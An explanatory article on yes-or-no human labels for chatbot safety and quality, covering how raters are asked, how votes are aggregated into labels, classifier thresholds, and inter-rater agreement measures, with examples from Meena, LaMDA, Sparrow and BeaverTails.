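# Yes-or-no human labels for the quality and safety of chatbot responses, and the classifiers trained to predict them

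## What a yes-or-no label on a chatbot response is and how it is used

A yes-or-no label, or binary label, records a human judgement of one property of one chatbot response, such as whether it is safe or makes sense. The person judging, called a rater, may be a crowdworker (someone who does small paid tasks online), a trained annotator or an expert such as a doctor. Raters read the response and the conversation before it, called the context, and answer a fixed question. Developers store each answer as 1 or 0 and use thousands of them to train a classifier, a model that takes a context and a response and estimates the probability that raters would say yes. They use that probability to block responses, choose the best of several, or train the chatbot itself.

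Raters judge a response in the context of the conversation. For example, "Yes, that's fine" is a harmless answer to a question about taking a tablet with food, but a dangerous one if the user asked about taking twice as many tablets. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, found that whether a message is offensive often depends on the messages before it, and that classifiers that made good use of the conversation did much better than classifiers given only single sentences.

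### A running example

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have had a headache for four days and asks whether to double their dose of a painkiller. The chatbot might give any of three replies. Reply A offers only sympathy. Reply B says that doubling the dose is fine. Reply C says to stay within the dose on the packet and see a doctor. Raters answer two questions about each reply.

| Reply | Safe? | Specific to the context? |
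|---|---|---|
| A: sympathy only | Yes | No |
| B: doubling the dose is fine | No | Yes |
| C: stay within the packet dose, see a doctor | Yes | Yes |

Neither question alone is enough to single out reply C. If a developer asked only about safety, a chatbot that sympathised with users but didn't help them would score as high as one that gave good advice. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) faced a similar problem in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They asked raters whether responses were specific as well as sensible, because a chatbot can consistently make sense by giving vague replies.

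The "yes" for reply A also depends on how the instructions to raters define "safe". In the table, a reply is unsafe only if it contains advice that could injure the user. Some instructions are stricter. Under the guidelines in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a reply to someone who hints at self-harm is inappropriate unless it links to health resources, even if it is supportive. A similar rule for medical questions would change reply A's label from safe to unsafe.

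Raters will not always agree, so developers usually ask several. Suppose five people read reply B. Four call it unsafe, and the fifth calls it safe, assuming that the user has been taking a very low dose. An aggregation rule turns these votes into one label. Under the rule "at least 3 of 5", reply B is labeled unsafe. The dissenting vote is lost unless the developer stores the share of raters who said "unsafe", here 0.8, as a soft label.

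### Labels, scales and comparisons

Yes-or-no labels are one of several ways to ask people about a response. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), a study of how to evaluate chatbots, compares the main ones. On a rating scale, the rater gives a number from 1 to 5 for some quality, such as consistency. In a comparison, the rater picks which of two conversations better fits a description. With binary labels, the rater answers yes or no for each of the chatbot's turns. Raters can also make comparisons turn by turn. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and, after every message they sent, chose between two candidate replies in answer to questions such as "Which next response from your partner sounds more human?"

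A rating scale can record more information than a yes-or-no label. On a five-point scale, a rater could give reply B a 2 and a reply that recommends ten tablets at once a 1, while a yes-or-no label would mark both as unsafe. But it is hard to keep the meaning of a 2 consistent over hundreds of responses and to get other raters to share it. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that comparisons are easier because raters can pick the better of two conversations without a standard that carries over to the next pair. Yes-or-no questions fall somewhere between scales and comparisons, because raters still need a standard, but it has one dividing line instead of the four on a five-point scale.

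A comparison doesn't show whether the winner is any good. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a paper on computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a poor method that wins by a wide margin because the other is very poor. Likewise, most raters would presumably prefer reply A to reply B, even though reply A doesn't give the user with the headache an answer.

The same gap appears in the mathematics. Developers commonly analyse comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each response a score r and assumes that

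P(raters prefer response 1 to response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If reply C scores 2 and reply B scores −1, the difference is 3, and the model predicts that raters prefer C about 95% of the time. Subtracting 10 from both scores doesn't change the prediction. Comparisons between replies to the same message can therefore determine how far apart their scores are, but not what score is good enough. A classifier trained on binary labels typically uses σ(s), where s is the score of a single response, so shifting the score does change the prediction.

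Converting comparisons into yes-or-no labels requires an assumption. In *KTO*, a method for training chatbots on such labels, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) counted every winner of a comparison as desirable and every loser as undesirable. They call this assumption naive, and the headache example shows why. Reply A would be labelled desirable if the rater saw it next to reply B, but undesirable if the rater saw it next to reply C.

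Some safety classifiers use more than two labels. According to *Bielik Guard* (2026), Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" grade between safe and unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier for users' requests whose labels also name the kind of risk, though its developers reduce them to safe or unsafe when they report how well it works. Finer grades can help a developer choose how to handle a doubtful message, but the final decision on whether to let it through is still yes-or-no.

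### Why developers ask yes-or-no questions

The usual reasons for collecting yes-or-no labels instead of comparisons are speed and cost. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe binary judgements as "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect" than comparisons. They offer this as a motive for their method and do not measure it, but it is plausible, because a comparison needs two responses to the same message and a chatbot ordinarily gives only one. The user with the headache sees only reply B and can click thumbs-down on it. To get a comparison, the developer would have to generate a second reply and persuade someone to read both.

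Simple questions also suit raters with little training. Adiwardana and colleagues tried several sets of questions before choosing two yes-or-no ones, partly because crowdworkers found them easy to understand and partly because raters agreed less on more subjective questions.

Yes-or-no labels also give a rate that can be tracked over time. If raters label 1,000 responses from this month's chatbot and find 20 unsafe, the unsafe rate is 2%, and the developer can compare it with next month's rate, provided that the conversations, the question and the raters stay much the same. Pairwise comparisons give a win rate against another system, which changes when that other system does. Comparing every pair among n systems also takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so ten versions of a chatbot need 45, while labelling needs only ten batches of responses.

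### From a probability to a decision

A classifier outputs a probability, and the developer sets a threshold at which that probability counts as a yes. Suppose that a safety classifier gives reply A a 0.03 probability of being unsafe, reply B 0.90 and reply C 0.35. Reply C is harmless, but it mentions doses and painkillers, as many unsafe replies do, which may explain its middling score. With a threshold of 0.5, the system correctly blocks reply B and lets the other two through.

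Lower the threshold to 0.3 and the system blocks reply C as well. That is a false positive: the classifier flags a response that raters labelled safe. Raise it to 0.95 and reply B reaches the user, which is a false negative, an unsafe response that the classifier misses. ("Positive" here means only that the answer to "is this unsafe?" is yes. Some developers store "safe" as 1 instead, and then the two terms swap places.)

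A threshold can remove both kinds of error only if the classifier scores every unsafe response above every safe one. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains that raising the threshold generally reduces both correct and mistaken flags, and that 0.5 is a bad choice when one kind of error is worse than the other or one class is rare. Both conditions tend to hold for chatbots. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) notes that too many false alarms spoil the conversation, while missed cases let toxic language in. For medical advice, most people would accept some needless blocking to stop reply B, though a user who never sees reply C also loses something.

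At a given threshold, a classifier's precision is the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, and its recall is the share of unsafe responses that it flags. If the classifier flags 30 of the 1,000 responses in the earlier example, and 15 of those are among the 20 unsafe ones, its precision is 15/30, or 50%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. It blocks 15 safe responses like reply C and lets through five unsafe ones like reply B.

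Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not show most of this. The classifier makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions (15 false positives and 5 false negatives), so its accuracy is 98%. A classifier that flagged nothing would also make 20 mistakes and score 98%, but its recall would be zero.

All of these figures are calculated as if the raters' labels were correct. If the raters had wrongly labeled reply B safe, a classifier that flagged it would be marked as producing a false positive. High precision and recall show that a classifier reproduces the labels well, but how useful that is depends on how accurate the labels are.

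### Blocking, ranking and rewarding

The simplest use of the classifier is as an output filter, which withholds any response that scores too high and sends something else instead. A developer can also have the chatbot write several candidates and use classifiers to choose among them. With the three headache replies, a safety classifier removes B, and a classifier trained on the specificity labels then ranks C above A. Neither use changes the chatbot itself, so it would still write reply B, and the system would have to catch it each time.

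In reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces a response and receives a number for it, called the reward signal. Training then adjusts the chatbot slightly to make responses with high numbers more likely. Developers often get the reward signal from a model trained on comparisons, but they can also get it from a classifier trained on binary labels, for example by using the classifier's estimate of the probability that a response is safe.

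With the scores above, that reward would be 0.10 for reply B, 0.65 for reply C and 0.97 for reply A. Training on safety alone would steer the chatbot away from the dangerous advice in reply B, but it would also favour the empty sympathy of reply A over reply C, which the user needed. A second reward for specificity would counteract this preference, and the developer would have to decide how much weight to give each reward.

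Some methods don't use a separate classifier. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes one that trains the chatbot directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, using the chatbot's own probabilities in place of a classifier's predictions.

### A short history

The approach comes from the moderation of online comments. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, had crowdworkers mark more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not, then used a classifier in place of the crowdworkers to score all 63 million comments in their collection. Chatbot developers had reason to borrow the method because, earlier in 2016, users had goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into offensive language and the company had shut it down. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues trained classifiers on offensive messages within conversations. Over the next three years, researchers at Google and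 Facebook built chatbots around such labels, including Google's Meena (Adiwardana and colleagues) and its successor LaMDA (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which had classifiers for both safety and quality. In 2023, Inan and colleagues at Meta released Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to read a conversation along with a list of forbidden content and answer "safe" or "unsafe". They argued that existing moderation tools did not distinguish the risks in a user's message from those in a chatbot's reply, and that each tool enforced one fixed policy. Separate classifiers of this kind, now known as guard models, have become the prevailing design, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). Other open examples include ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and WildGuard. Some newer guard models reason from a written policy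 that the developer supplies, which reduces the need for labelled examples, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which presented such a model, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples could still do better.

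## How raters are asked, and how their votes become a label

The headache example took the question "Safe?" as given, but a developer has to decide what raters see, how to phrase the question, how to treat unsure raters and how to combine the answers. Any of these choices can change a label from yes to no. Google's chatbots Meena and LaMDA are useful examples because their developers described the procedure in detail and later projects changed almost every step.

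### What raters judge

In most procedures, raters judge one response in its context. Adiwardana and colleagues tested the chatbot Meena this way in two settings. In the first, Meena wrote the next message for each of 1,477 fixed contexts of one to three turns, and five crowdworkers labelled each message. In the second, a crowdworker chatted with Meena about anything for 14 to 28 turns and labelled Meena's messages. Fixed contexts let a developer compare chatbots on the same material, but the results depend on who chose the contexts. Free conversation avoids this problem, but the crowdworker is then judging a conversation they took part in.

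For LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues had some crowdworkers hold conversations and others label the responses. They collected 6,400 conversations of 14 to 30 turns each for the quality labels. They report a total of 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another, without explaining the difference. The smaller figure can't include every turn, since that would be fewer than ten per conversation. It is about half the larger one, so it may count only LaMDA's turns, which are the ones raters labelled.

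A rater who sees the context can't say whether the response would have looked harmful without it, so Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, collected labels for their dataset DiaSafety in two steps. Raters first saw the response alone and said whether it was unsafe. If they judged it safe, raters then saw it with the message before it and answered again. A reply such as "that's a good option" passes the first time but fails the second if the user had asked about suicide. The second answer became the label, so every unsafe example in DiaSafety looks harmless alone. The dataset therefore has no openly abusive responses, and Sun and colleagues recommend running an ordinary toxicity detector before a classifier trained on it.

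In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), raters judged each question and its answer as one unit. Most of the questions came from people trying to provoke a chatbot, so many were already harmful, and raters had to decide whether the answer removed the risk. For example, an answer to an antisemitic question made the pair unsafe if it agreed with the question or failed to object to it.

The largest unit is the whole conversation. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) used it for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions with evidence from web searches. Raters said whether Sparrow had broken a given rule at any point in the conversation. Suppose a chatbot first tells the user with the headache to stay within the packet dose, then gives in when the user insists. The conversation gets one label, "broke the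 rule", and the label doesn't show which message broke it.

### How the question is worded

Meena's raters were told to call a response sensible only if it was completely reasonable in context. Anything confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong counted against it, so the label covers accuracy as well as coherence. Reply B, which tells the user that doubling the dose is fine, is coherent but wrong. A rater who knows it is wrong should mark it as not sensible, but one who doesn't will probably mark it as sensible.

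The instructions explained "specific" with an example. If someone says they love tennis, a remark about Roger Federer is specific, but "That's nice" is not, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. LaMDA's raters answered nearly the same two questions and a third, on whether the response was interesting. They were to say yes if it would catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was insightful, unexpected or witty.

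Adiwardana and colleagues asked raters whether a response was sensible and whether it was specific, and found in their pilots that further questions added no information. They also checked these two questions against a single broad one, whether the response looked like something a person might say. Across the chatbots they compared, the average of the sensible and specific scores correlated very closely with the answers to the broad question (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit). The broad question would therefore have ranked the chatbots in much the same way, but they preferred the two narrower questions because they considered them more objective.

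"Safe" needs a longer definition. For LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues grouped 22 kinds of content to avoid under risks of harm, unjust impacts on groups of people, and harmful misinformation or divisive opinion. The list includes advice about medical issues and drugs. Read literally, that makes reply C unsafe, although it only tells the user to stay within the packet dose and see a doctor. Sparrow's rule forbids medical advice but tells the chatbot to suggest a doctor, so reply C breaks the rule with its dosage advice and follows it by recommending a doctor. The BeaverTails instructions focus on whether statements about personal safety are correct, and reply C would pass. Raters could therefore judge the same reply unsafe under LaMDA's definition, doubtful under Sparrow's rule and safe under the BeaverTails instructions without any of them making a mistake.

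The BeaverTails instructions are looser in another way. For example, they class an answer that gets the facts about January 6 entirely wrong as safe, because the error doesn't touch safety, law or morality. A classifier trained on these labels can therefore call an answer "safe" even if it contains ordinary falsehoods, which the labels were never meant to catch.

Questions also differ in the kind of judgement they require. For one of DiaSafety's categories, raters had to imagine being the user and answer, "would you somehow be offended by the bot's response?" That calls for a personal reaction, even though the guidelines list signs of offensiveness to look for. For another category, raters judged whether the reply expresses bias against a racial, ethnic or gender group, which is closer to applying a rule.

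### One general question or many specific ones

Sparrow's developers divided good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Each rater saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then said whether it had. Raters know best what they were trying to achieve, but after working to produce a violation they may also be inclined to see one, which is a reason to have someone else check.

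Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules were worth using instead of a general one. They collected 1,078 conversations with an earlier, less guarded version of the chatbot. In 538 of them, participants tried to make it break one specific rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break a general rule against statements "that could be considered harmful", which listed the specific harm rules as examples. New raters then judged every conversation against every rule, with two raters per rule and at most five rules per rater for each conversation.

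Participants who aimed at a specific rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which few people seem to think of when told to look for harm, even with the rule in front of them. Raters also agreed more about whether any specific rule had been broken than about whether the conversation was harmful in general (0.53 against 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

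At least 19 of the conversations aimed at the general rule turned up harms that no specific rule covered, all of them misinformation or dangerous information. That is only about 3% (the paper gives the total here as 566, not 540), but a developer who asked only the specific questions would have had no label for these cases.

Glaese and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict whether a conversation broke any rule. One read the text of each rule along with the conversation, and the other gave a single overall score. The first did better, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen harmless case.) With half the training data, the gap widened to 0.81 against 0.69. This suggests that it helps to tell a classifier which rule to apply. It doesn't show that answers to specific questions make better training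 data than answers to a general one, because both classifiers learned from raters' answers to the specific questions. The test set also had only around 160 conversations.

Checking a conversation against every rule takes raters a lot of work, and they did this for Sparrow only in this test. Normally they judged a Sparrow conversation against only one or a few rules, so a conversation labelled as following the rule on financial advice might still contain an insult. The developer also has to decide how many ratings to collect for each rule. Sparrow's training data had 4,302 ratings for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions and only 284 for the rule against sexual aggression, partly because the researchers limited how much harmful material raters had to see. LaMDA's raters judged every response against all the safety objectives, so no objective was skipped, but each rater had more to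 do.

### What happens to doubt

LaMDA's raters could answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". On the quality questions, which asked whether a response was sensible, specific and interesting, only "yes" counted in its favour. The safety questions asked whether the response violated an objective, so only "no" counted in its favour. "Maybe" was therefore treated as an unfavourable answer to every question.

The written instructions for the quality questions also made a 0 more likely, because raters in doubt were to choose "does not make sense", "not specific" or "not interesting". The first step of fact-checking had the opposite default. Raters who were unsure whether a response made a factual claim were to say that it did, so that the claim would be checked. In each case, the developers chose the default that they thought would do less harm if it was wrong. As a result, a 1 for quality means that most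 raters were fairly confident, while a 0 may mean that the response clearly failed or that raters were unsure.

Sparrow's raters had five options, from "definitely break" to "definitely follow", with "unsure" in the middle. Glaese and colleagues merged the two options on each side and threw the unsure ratings away. If 100 ratings include 20 for "break", 70 for "follow" and 10 for "unsure", dropping the unsure ones gives a violation rate of 20 in 90, or 22%. Counting them as violations, as LaMDA did, gives 30%. Dropping them also means that a classifier trained on Sparrow's labels gets a smaller share of borderline cases in training than in use.

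Ji and colleagues had raters attach a confidence score from 0 to 3 to each answer. This seems better when raters have time for it, because it records their doubt without letting it determine the label, and users of the data can decide how to treat that doubt.

### The order of the questions

Adiwardana and colleagues asked about sensibleness first because it is the more basic and concrete quality. Only a rater who said yes went on to the question about specificity, and a response rated not sensible counted as not specific. In LaMDA's evaluation, raters saw the question about interest only if they had also answered yes to "specific".

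The gates keep a nonsensical reply from getting credit for being on topic, but they also change what the later labels mean. In the headache table, raters answered the two questions separately, and reply B counted as specific. With Meena's gate, a rater who recognised the advice as wrong would not be asked the second question, and reply B would score 0 on both.

Each LaMDA rater went on to the next question only after answering yes to the one before, but the votes were counted out of all the raters. Suppose three of five raters call a response sensible, which is just enough for it to pass. Only those three are asked whether it is specific, and two say yes. The response is labeled not specific because it has two votes out of five, even though two-thirds of the raters who were asked said yes. A response that barely passes the first question therefore needs a yes from every remaining rater to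 pass the second. LaMDA's overall quality score was the average of the three labels, and a response that failed the first question failed all three.

For the first two weeks, Ji and colleagues had raters label each answer as safe or unsafe and, in the same sitting, rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters and researchers disagreed about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like, and much of the ranking data was unusable. The researchers then split the work into two stages. Raters settled the safety labels first, and the people doing the ranking saw those labels and had to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. As with the gates, a mistake in the first stage affects the second, though here a rater could flag a label that looked wrong.

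### Choosing and training raters

LaMDA's developers tested several versions of the safety task on ten people, each of whom labelled 25 conversations. Four experts also judged 100 conversations and matched each judgement to an objective, giving the developers reference answers for checking the crowdworkers. In the end, 116 people in the United States did the safety labelling.

Sun and colleagues hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They accepted workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate, included easy test questions, and rejected the work of anyone who failed them. Sparrow's raters were native English speakers in Britain with at least an undergraduate degree. They began with five to ten practice tasks, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation. For the rule ratings, the researchers kept only data from people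 who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. Ji and colleagues employed about 70 people full time, with a quality-control team that reviewed their labels and talked regularly to the researchers.

Checks like these catch people who click at random, but practice tasks with model answers also teach raters to judge responses as the developer would. A careful rater whose idea of an insult is broader than the developer's can fail a check just as an inattentive one would. This matters little if the label is meant to record whether a response follows the developer's policy, but it matters more if the label is supposed to reflect what users in general would find acceptable.

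### From votes to a label

If each of n raters independently gives a certain answer with probability p, the chance that at least k of them give it is

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i raters out of n. The table applies this to the rules in these projects. The last column supposes a response that deserves to pass, and raters who each correctly pass it on a single question 90% of the time.

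| Procedure | Votes needed to pass one question | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, quality | 3 of 5 | 99.1% |
| LaMDA, safety; DiaSafety | 2 of 3 | 97.2% |
| BeaverTails, first release | 1 of 1 | 90.0% |
| Sparrow, specific-rule test | 2 of 2 (either rater can report a violation) | 81.0% |
| LaMDA, claims treated as common knowledge | 3 of 3 | 72.9% |

The last rule is strict for a reason. If all three raters knew a claim to be true, nobody looked it up, so a wrong vote there would have let an error through unchecked. (DiaSafety's rule applies to three of its five categories. Classifiers labelled the other two, including unauthorised medical advice.)

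In LaMDA's safety labels, a response counts as safe only if at least two of three raters answer "no" when asked whether it violates each safety objective. Votes of "no", "maybe" and "maybe" on one objective therefore make it unsafe, even if no rater answers "yes" on any objective.

Requiring a pass on every objective makes small errors add up. For a harmless response and raters who are right 90% of the time, two of three clear a given objective with probability

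3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972.

If there are ten objectives and votes are independent, the chance that a harmless response passes all ten is 0.972¹⁰, or about 75%. The other quarter of harmless responses would be labeled "unsafe", even though voting had cut the error on each objective to under 3%. If raters instead answered one question for each of LaMDA's three broad headings, 92% would pass. If raters were right 99% of the time, more than 99% would pass even with ten objectives.

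The share of harmless responses labelled unsafe was probably smaller in LaMDA than in the ten-objective example. Of LaMDA's 48,348 labelled responses, 41,810 (86%) were labelled safe, even though some of the conversations were deliberate attempts to provoke the chatbot. That percentage couldn't be so high if only 75% of harmless responses passed.

Real votes are also not independent, which can raise or lower the share of harmless responses that pass all ten objectives. If mistaken objections fall mostly on the same few odd-looking responses, fewer responses are affected and the share rises from 75% towards 97%. But if the three raters tend to make the same mistakes, voting corrects fewer of them. In the extreme case where the raters always agree, the share of harmless responses that pass each objective falls back to 90%, and only 35% pass all ten.

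The strictness does help with harmful responses. If a response violates a single objective and each rater notices the violation 70% of the time, two or more raters miss it with probability 0.216. Even then, the response is labelled safe only if it also passes the other nine objectives, so it is labelled safe about 17% of the time and unsafe about 83%. About 5 of those 83 percentage points come only from mistaken objections on the other nine objectives, so in those cases the label is right by accident.

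A developer could instead ask each rater for an overall verdict and take the majority. In the ten-objective example, a single rater clears a harmless response on all ten objectives 35% of the time, and at least two of three raters do so 28% of the time, compared with 75% under LaMDA's rule. The two methods can also give different labels to a response that every rater objects to. Suppose three raters judge reply B as follows.

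| | Dangerous advice? | False medical claim? | Promotes a medicine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Rater 3 | No | No | Yes |

Each column has two "no" votes, so LaMDA's rule labels reply B safe. But all three raters think something is wrong with it, so a vote on overall verdicts would be unanimous for "unsafe". The two methods are more likely to disagree when objectives overlap, as these do, because raters can put the same fault under different headings.

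BeaverTails is closer to the second method. A question and answer count as safe only if the rater finds no risk in any of 14 categories. In the first release, of about 30,000 pairs, each pair had only one rater. Even a rater who is right 99% of the time on each category would wrongly fail about 13% of harmless pairs, again assuming independent errors. The larger release has 99,734 distinct pairs with an average of 3.34 ratings each. The product is roughly the 333,963 labels that Ji and colleagues report, so they seem to have kept each rater's label separate. Users of the data can therefore apply a majority rule, apply a stricter one, or keep the share of "unsafe" votes as a soft label.

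## How far raters agree

An aggregation rule turns even a 3–2 split into a single label, so the label alone doesn't show whether five other raters would have reached the same one. To find out, developers have two or more people label the same responses and measure how often their answers match. A label that depends heavily on who gave it reveals little about the response. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, though, because raters can share a mistake.

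### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two raters give the same answer. With more than two raters, it is usually the average over all pairs. Five raters form ten pairs. If four raters call reply B unsafe and one calls it safe, six of the ten pairs agree, so the agreement on reply B is 60%.

This figure is misleading when one answer is rare, as "unsafe" usually is. Suppose two raters label the same 1,000 responses. Each flags 50 as unsafe, but only 20 of these are the same responses.

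| | Rater 2: unsafe | Rater 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: unsafe | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Rater 1: safe | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two raters agree on 940 of the 1,000 responses, or 94%, but when one flags a response, the other flags it only 40% of the time. Nearly all the agreement comes from responses that both passed. If each rater had flagged 50 responses at random, they would still have agreed on about 90%.

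Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, from two raters who say yes as often as these do:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

By chance, both raters would flag a response with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so Pₑ = 0.905. Kappa is then κ = 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37, a little over a third of the way from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1). Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than chance would predict.

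Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the share of pairs of ratings of the same response that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if pairs were drawn at random from all the ratings in the study. With n ratings, of which n₁ are yes and n₀ are no, Dₑ = 2n₁n₀ / (n(n − 1)). The example has 2,000 ratings, 100 of them "unsafe", so Dₑ is about 0.095. Dₒ is 0.06, so alpha is also 0.37.

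Kappa and alpha differ more when one rater says yes much more often than the other. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives two examples in which a pair of raters agrees on 60 of 100 cases. The first pair says yes 70 and 60 times, and kappa is 0.13. The second pair says yes 30 and 60 times, and kappa is 0.26, even though these raters seem to be applying different standards. They would agree less often by chance, so the same 60% agreement gives a higher kappa. Alpha calculates chance agreement from the pooled ratings, which narrows the gap between the pairs to 0.13 and 0.20.

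Alpha can also be calculated when ratings are missing, which is common because each rater usually sees only some of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for several raters, requires the same number of ratings for every response, so analysts have to drop responses with too few. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted half the ratings at random from simulated datasets. Fleiss' kappa was then about 25% too low, while alpha was off by less than 1%. With complete data, the two measures hardly differed.

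### When a low kappa is informative

Some statisticians see kappa's low values for rare answers as a defect. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* sets out the complaint: two raters may give most cases the same answer because they correctly recognise that most cases are alike, but the formula gives them no credit for this expertise. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another measure, the B-statistic, which for the table above is

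(20² + 920²) / (50 × 50 + 950 × 950) = 0.94.

Kappa depends on the proportion of responses that are unsafe as well as on the raters. Suppose two raters each judge 95% of safe responses and 95% of unsafe ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree 90.5% of the time whatever the proportion, but their kappa is 0.81 if half the responses are unsafe and 0.25 if only 2% are.

The lower kappa still reflects a real problem. When 2% of responses are unsafe, each of these raters flags 6.8% of all responses, and 72% of those flags are mistakes. The kappa of 0.25 is a better warning of this than the 90.5% agreement or the B-statistic of 0.90. Averaging over thousands of responses doesn't correct the error, because the developer would still measure an unsafe rate of 6.8% instead of 2%.

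For safety labels, it therefore makes sense to report agreement on each answer separately. Shankar and Bangdiwala trace this remedy to the statisticians Cicchetti and Feinstein. In the table, agreement on "unsafe" is 2 × 20 / (50 + 50), or 40%, and agreement on "safe" is 2 × 920 / (950 + 950), or 97%. Other researchers report several measures together. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compares language models acting as raters, gives percent agreement as well as alpha and kappa because alpha and kappa can drop or become unstable when one label dominates.

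### Published figures

Agreement figures for chatbot labels come from very different groups of raters. Meena's were ordinary crowdworkers. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) also used crowdworkers, but only those who had matched the researchers' own answers at least 80% of the time in a screening task. Three of them judged each of 1,725 responses. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) used 12 annotators, who attended regular training and had their work audited by the project leads. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users in serious mental distress. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators judged 185 responses to harmful requests using a fixed rubric.

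| Source | Raters | Question | Percent agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adiwardana and colleagues | 5 crowdworkers per response | Sensible? | 76% | α = 0.42 |
| Adiwardana and colleagues | 5 crowdworkers per response | Specific? | 66% | α = 0.30 |
| Ji and colleagues | Team of over 70 | Safe? | 81.68% | – |
| Rao and colleagues | 3 screened crowdworkers per response | Harmful? | – | Fleiss' κ = 0.50 |
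| Rao and colleagues | 3 screened crowdworkers per response | A refusal? | – | Fleiss' κ = 0.72 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | At least 3 of 12 trained annotators | Safe, needs caution, or which risk? | About 74% | – |
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Desirable? | 71–77% | – |
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | 2 annotators | Unsafe? | 99.5% | κ = 0.96 |
| *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* | 2 annotators | A refusal? | 98.9% | κ = 0.95 |

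The percentages can't be ranked because the agreement expected by chance varies. If Meena's 76% is an average over pairs of raters, the alpha reported with it implies that random votes would have agreed about 59% of the time. In BeaverTails, 55% of the labels were "unsafe". Random votes in that proportion would have agreed only 51% of the time, so the 81.68% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.63. Converting OpenAI's range to kappa requires knowing what share of responses the clinicians found undesirable. Agreement of 71–77% would mean a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54 if they rejected half the responses, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they rejected a fifth.

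OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to draw out bad responses, and raters find borderline cases harder, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that clinicians are worse raters than the BeaverTails team. For example, raters for *BabelSafe* (2026), a set of safety tests in 13 language settings, saw the relevant safety rule and judged whether each item broke it. They matched the dataset's label for 88.1% of the plain user requests but only 72.6% of the responses, which the developers had written to fall close to the line between safe and unsafe.

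Those two percentages measure how often each person agreed with a label that a language model had assigned, whereas the ones in the table measure how often people agreed with each other. If two raters each match the assigned label 72.6% of the time and err independently, they match each other only about 60% of the time.

The agreement figure from Ghosh and colleagues covers whole exchanges, so a harmful request can make the label "unsafe" even if the chatbot refused it. Their annotators also had more than two options, so two people could agree that an exchange was dangerous and still differ over whether it involved violence or a threat.

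The near-perfect agreement in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* comes from a small sample. A kappa of 0.963 with one disagreement in 183 implies that both annotators called only about 14 responses unsafe. If they had disagreed on three of those, kappa would have fallen to about 0.83. The calculation also excludes two responses that at least one annotator rated "uncertain". Even so, the result shows two people with a clear rubric can agree closely on some material. When a user makes an openly harmful request, it is often obvious whether the chatbot complied.

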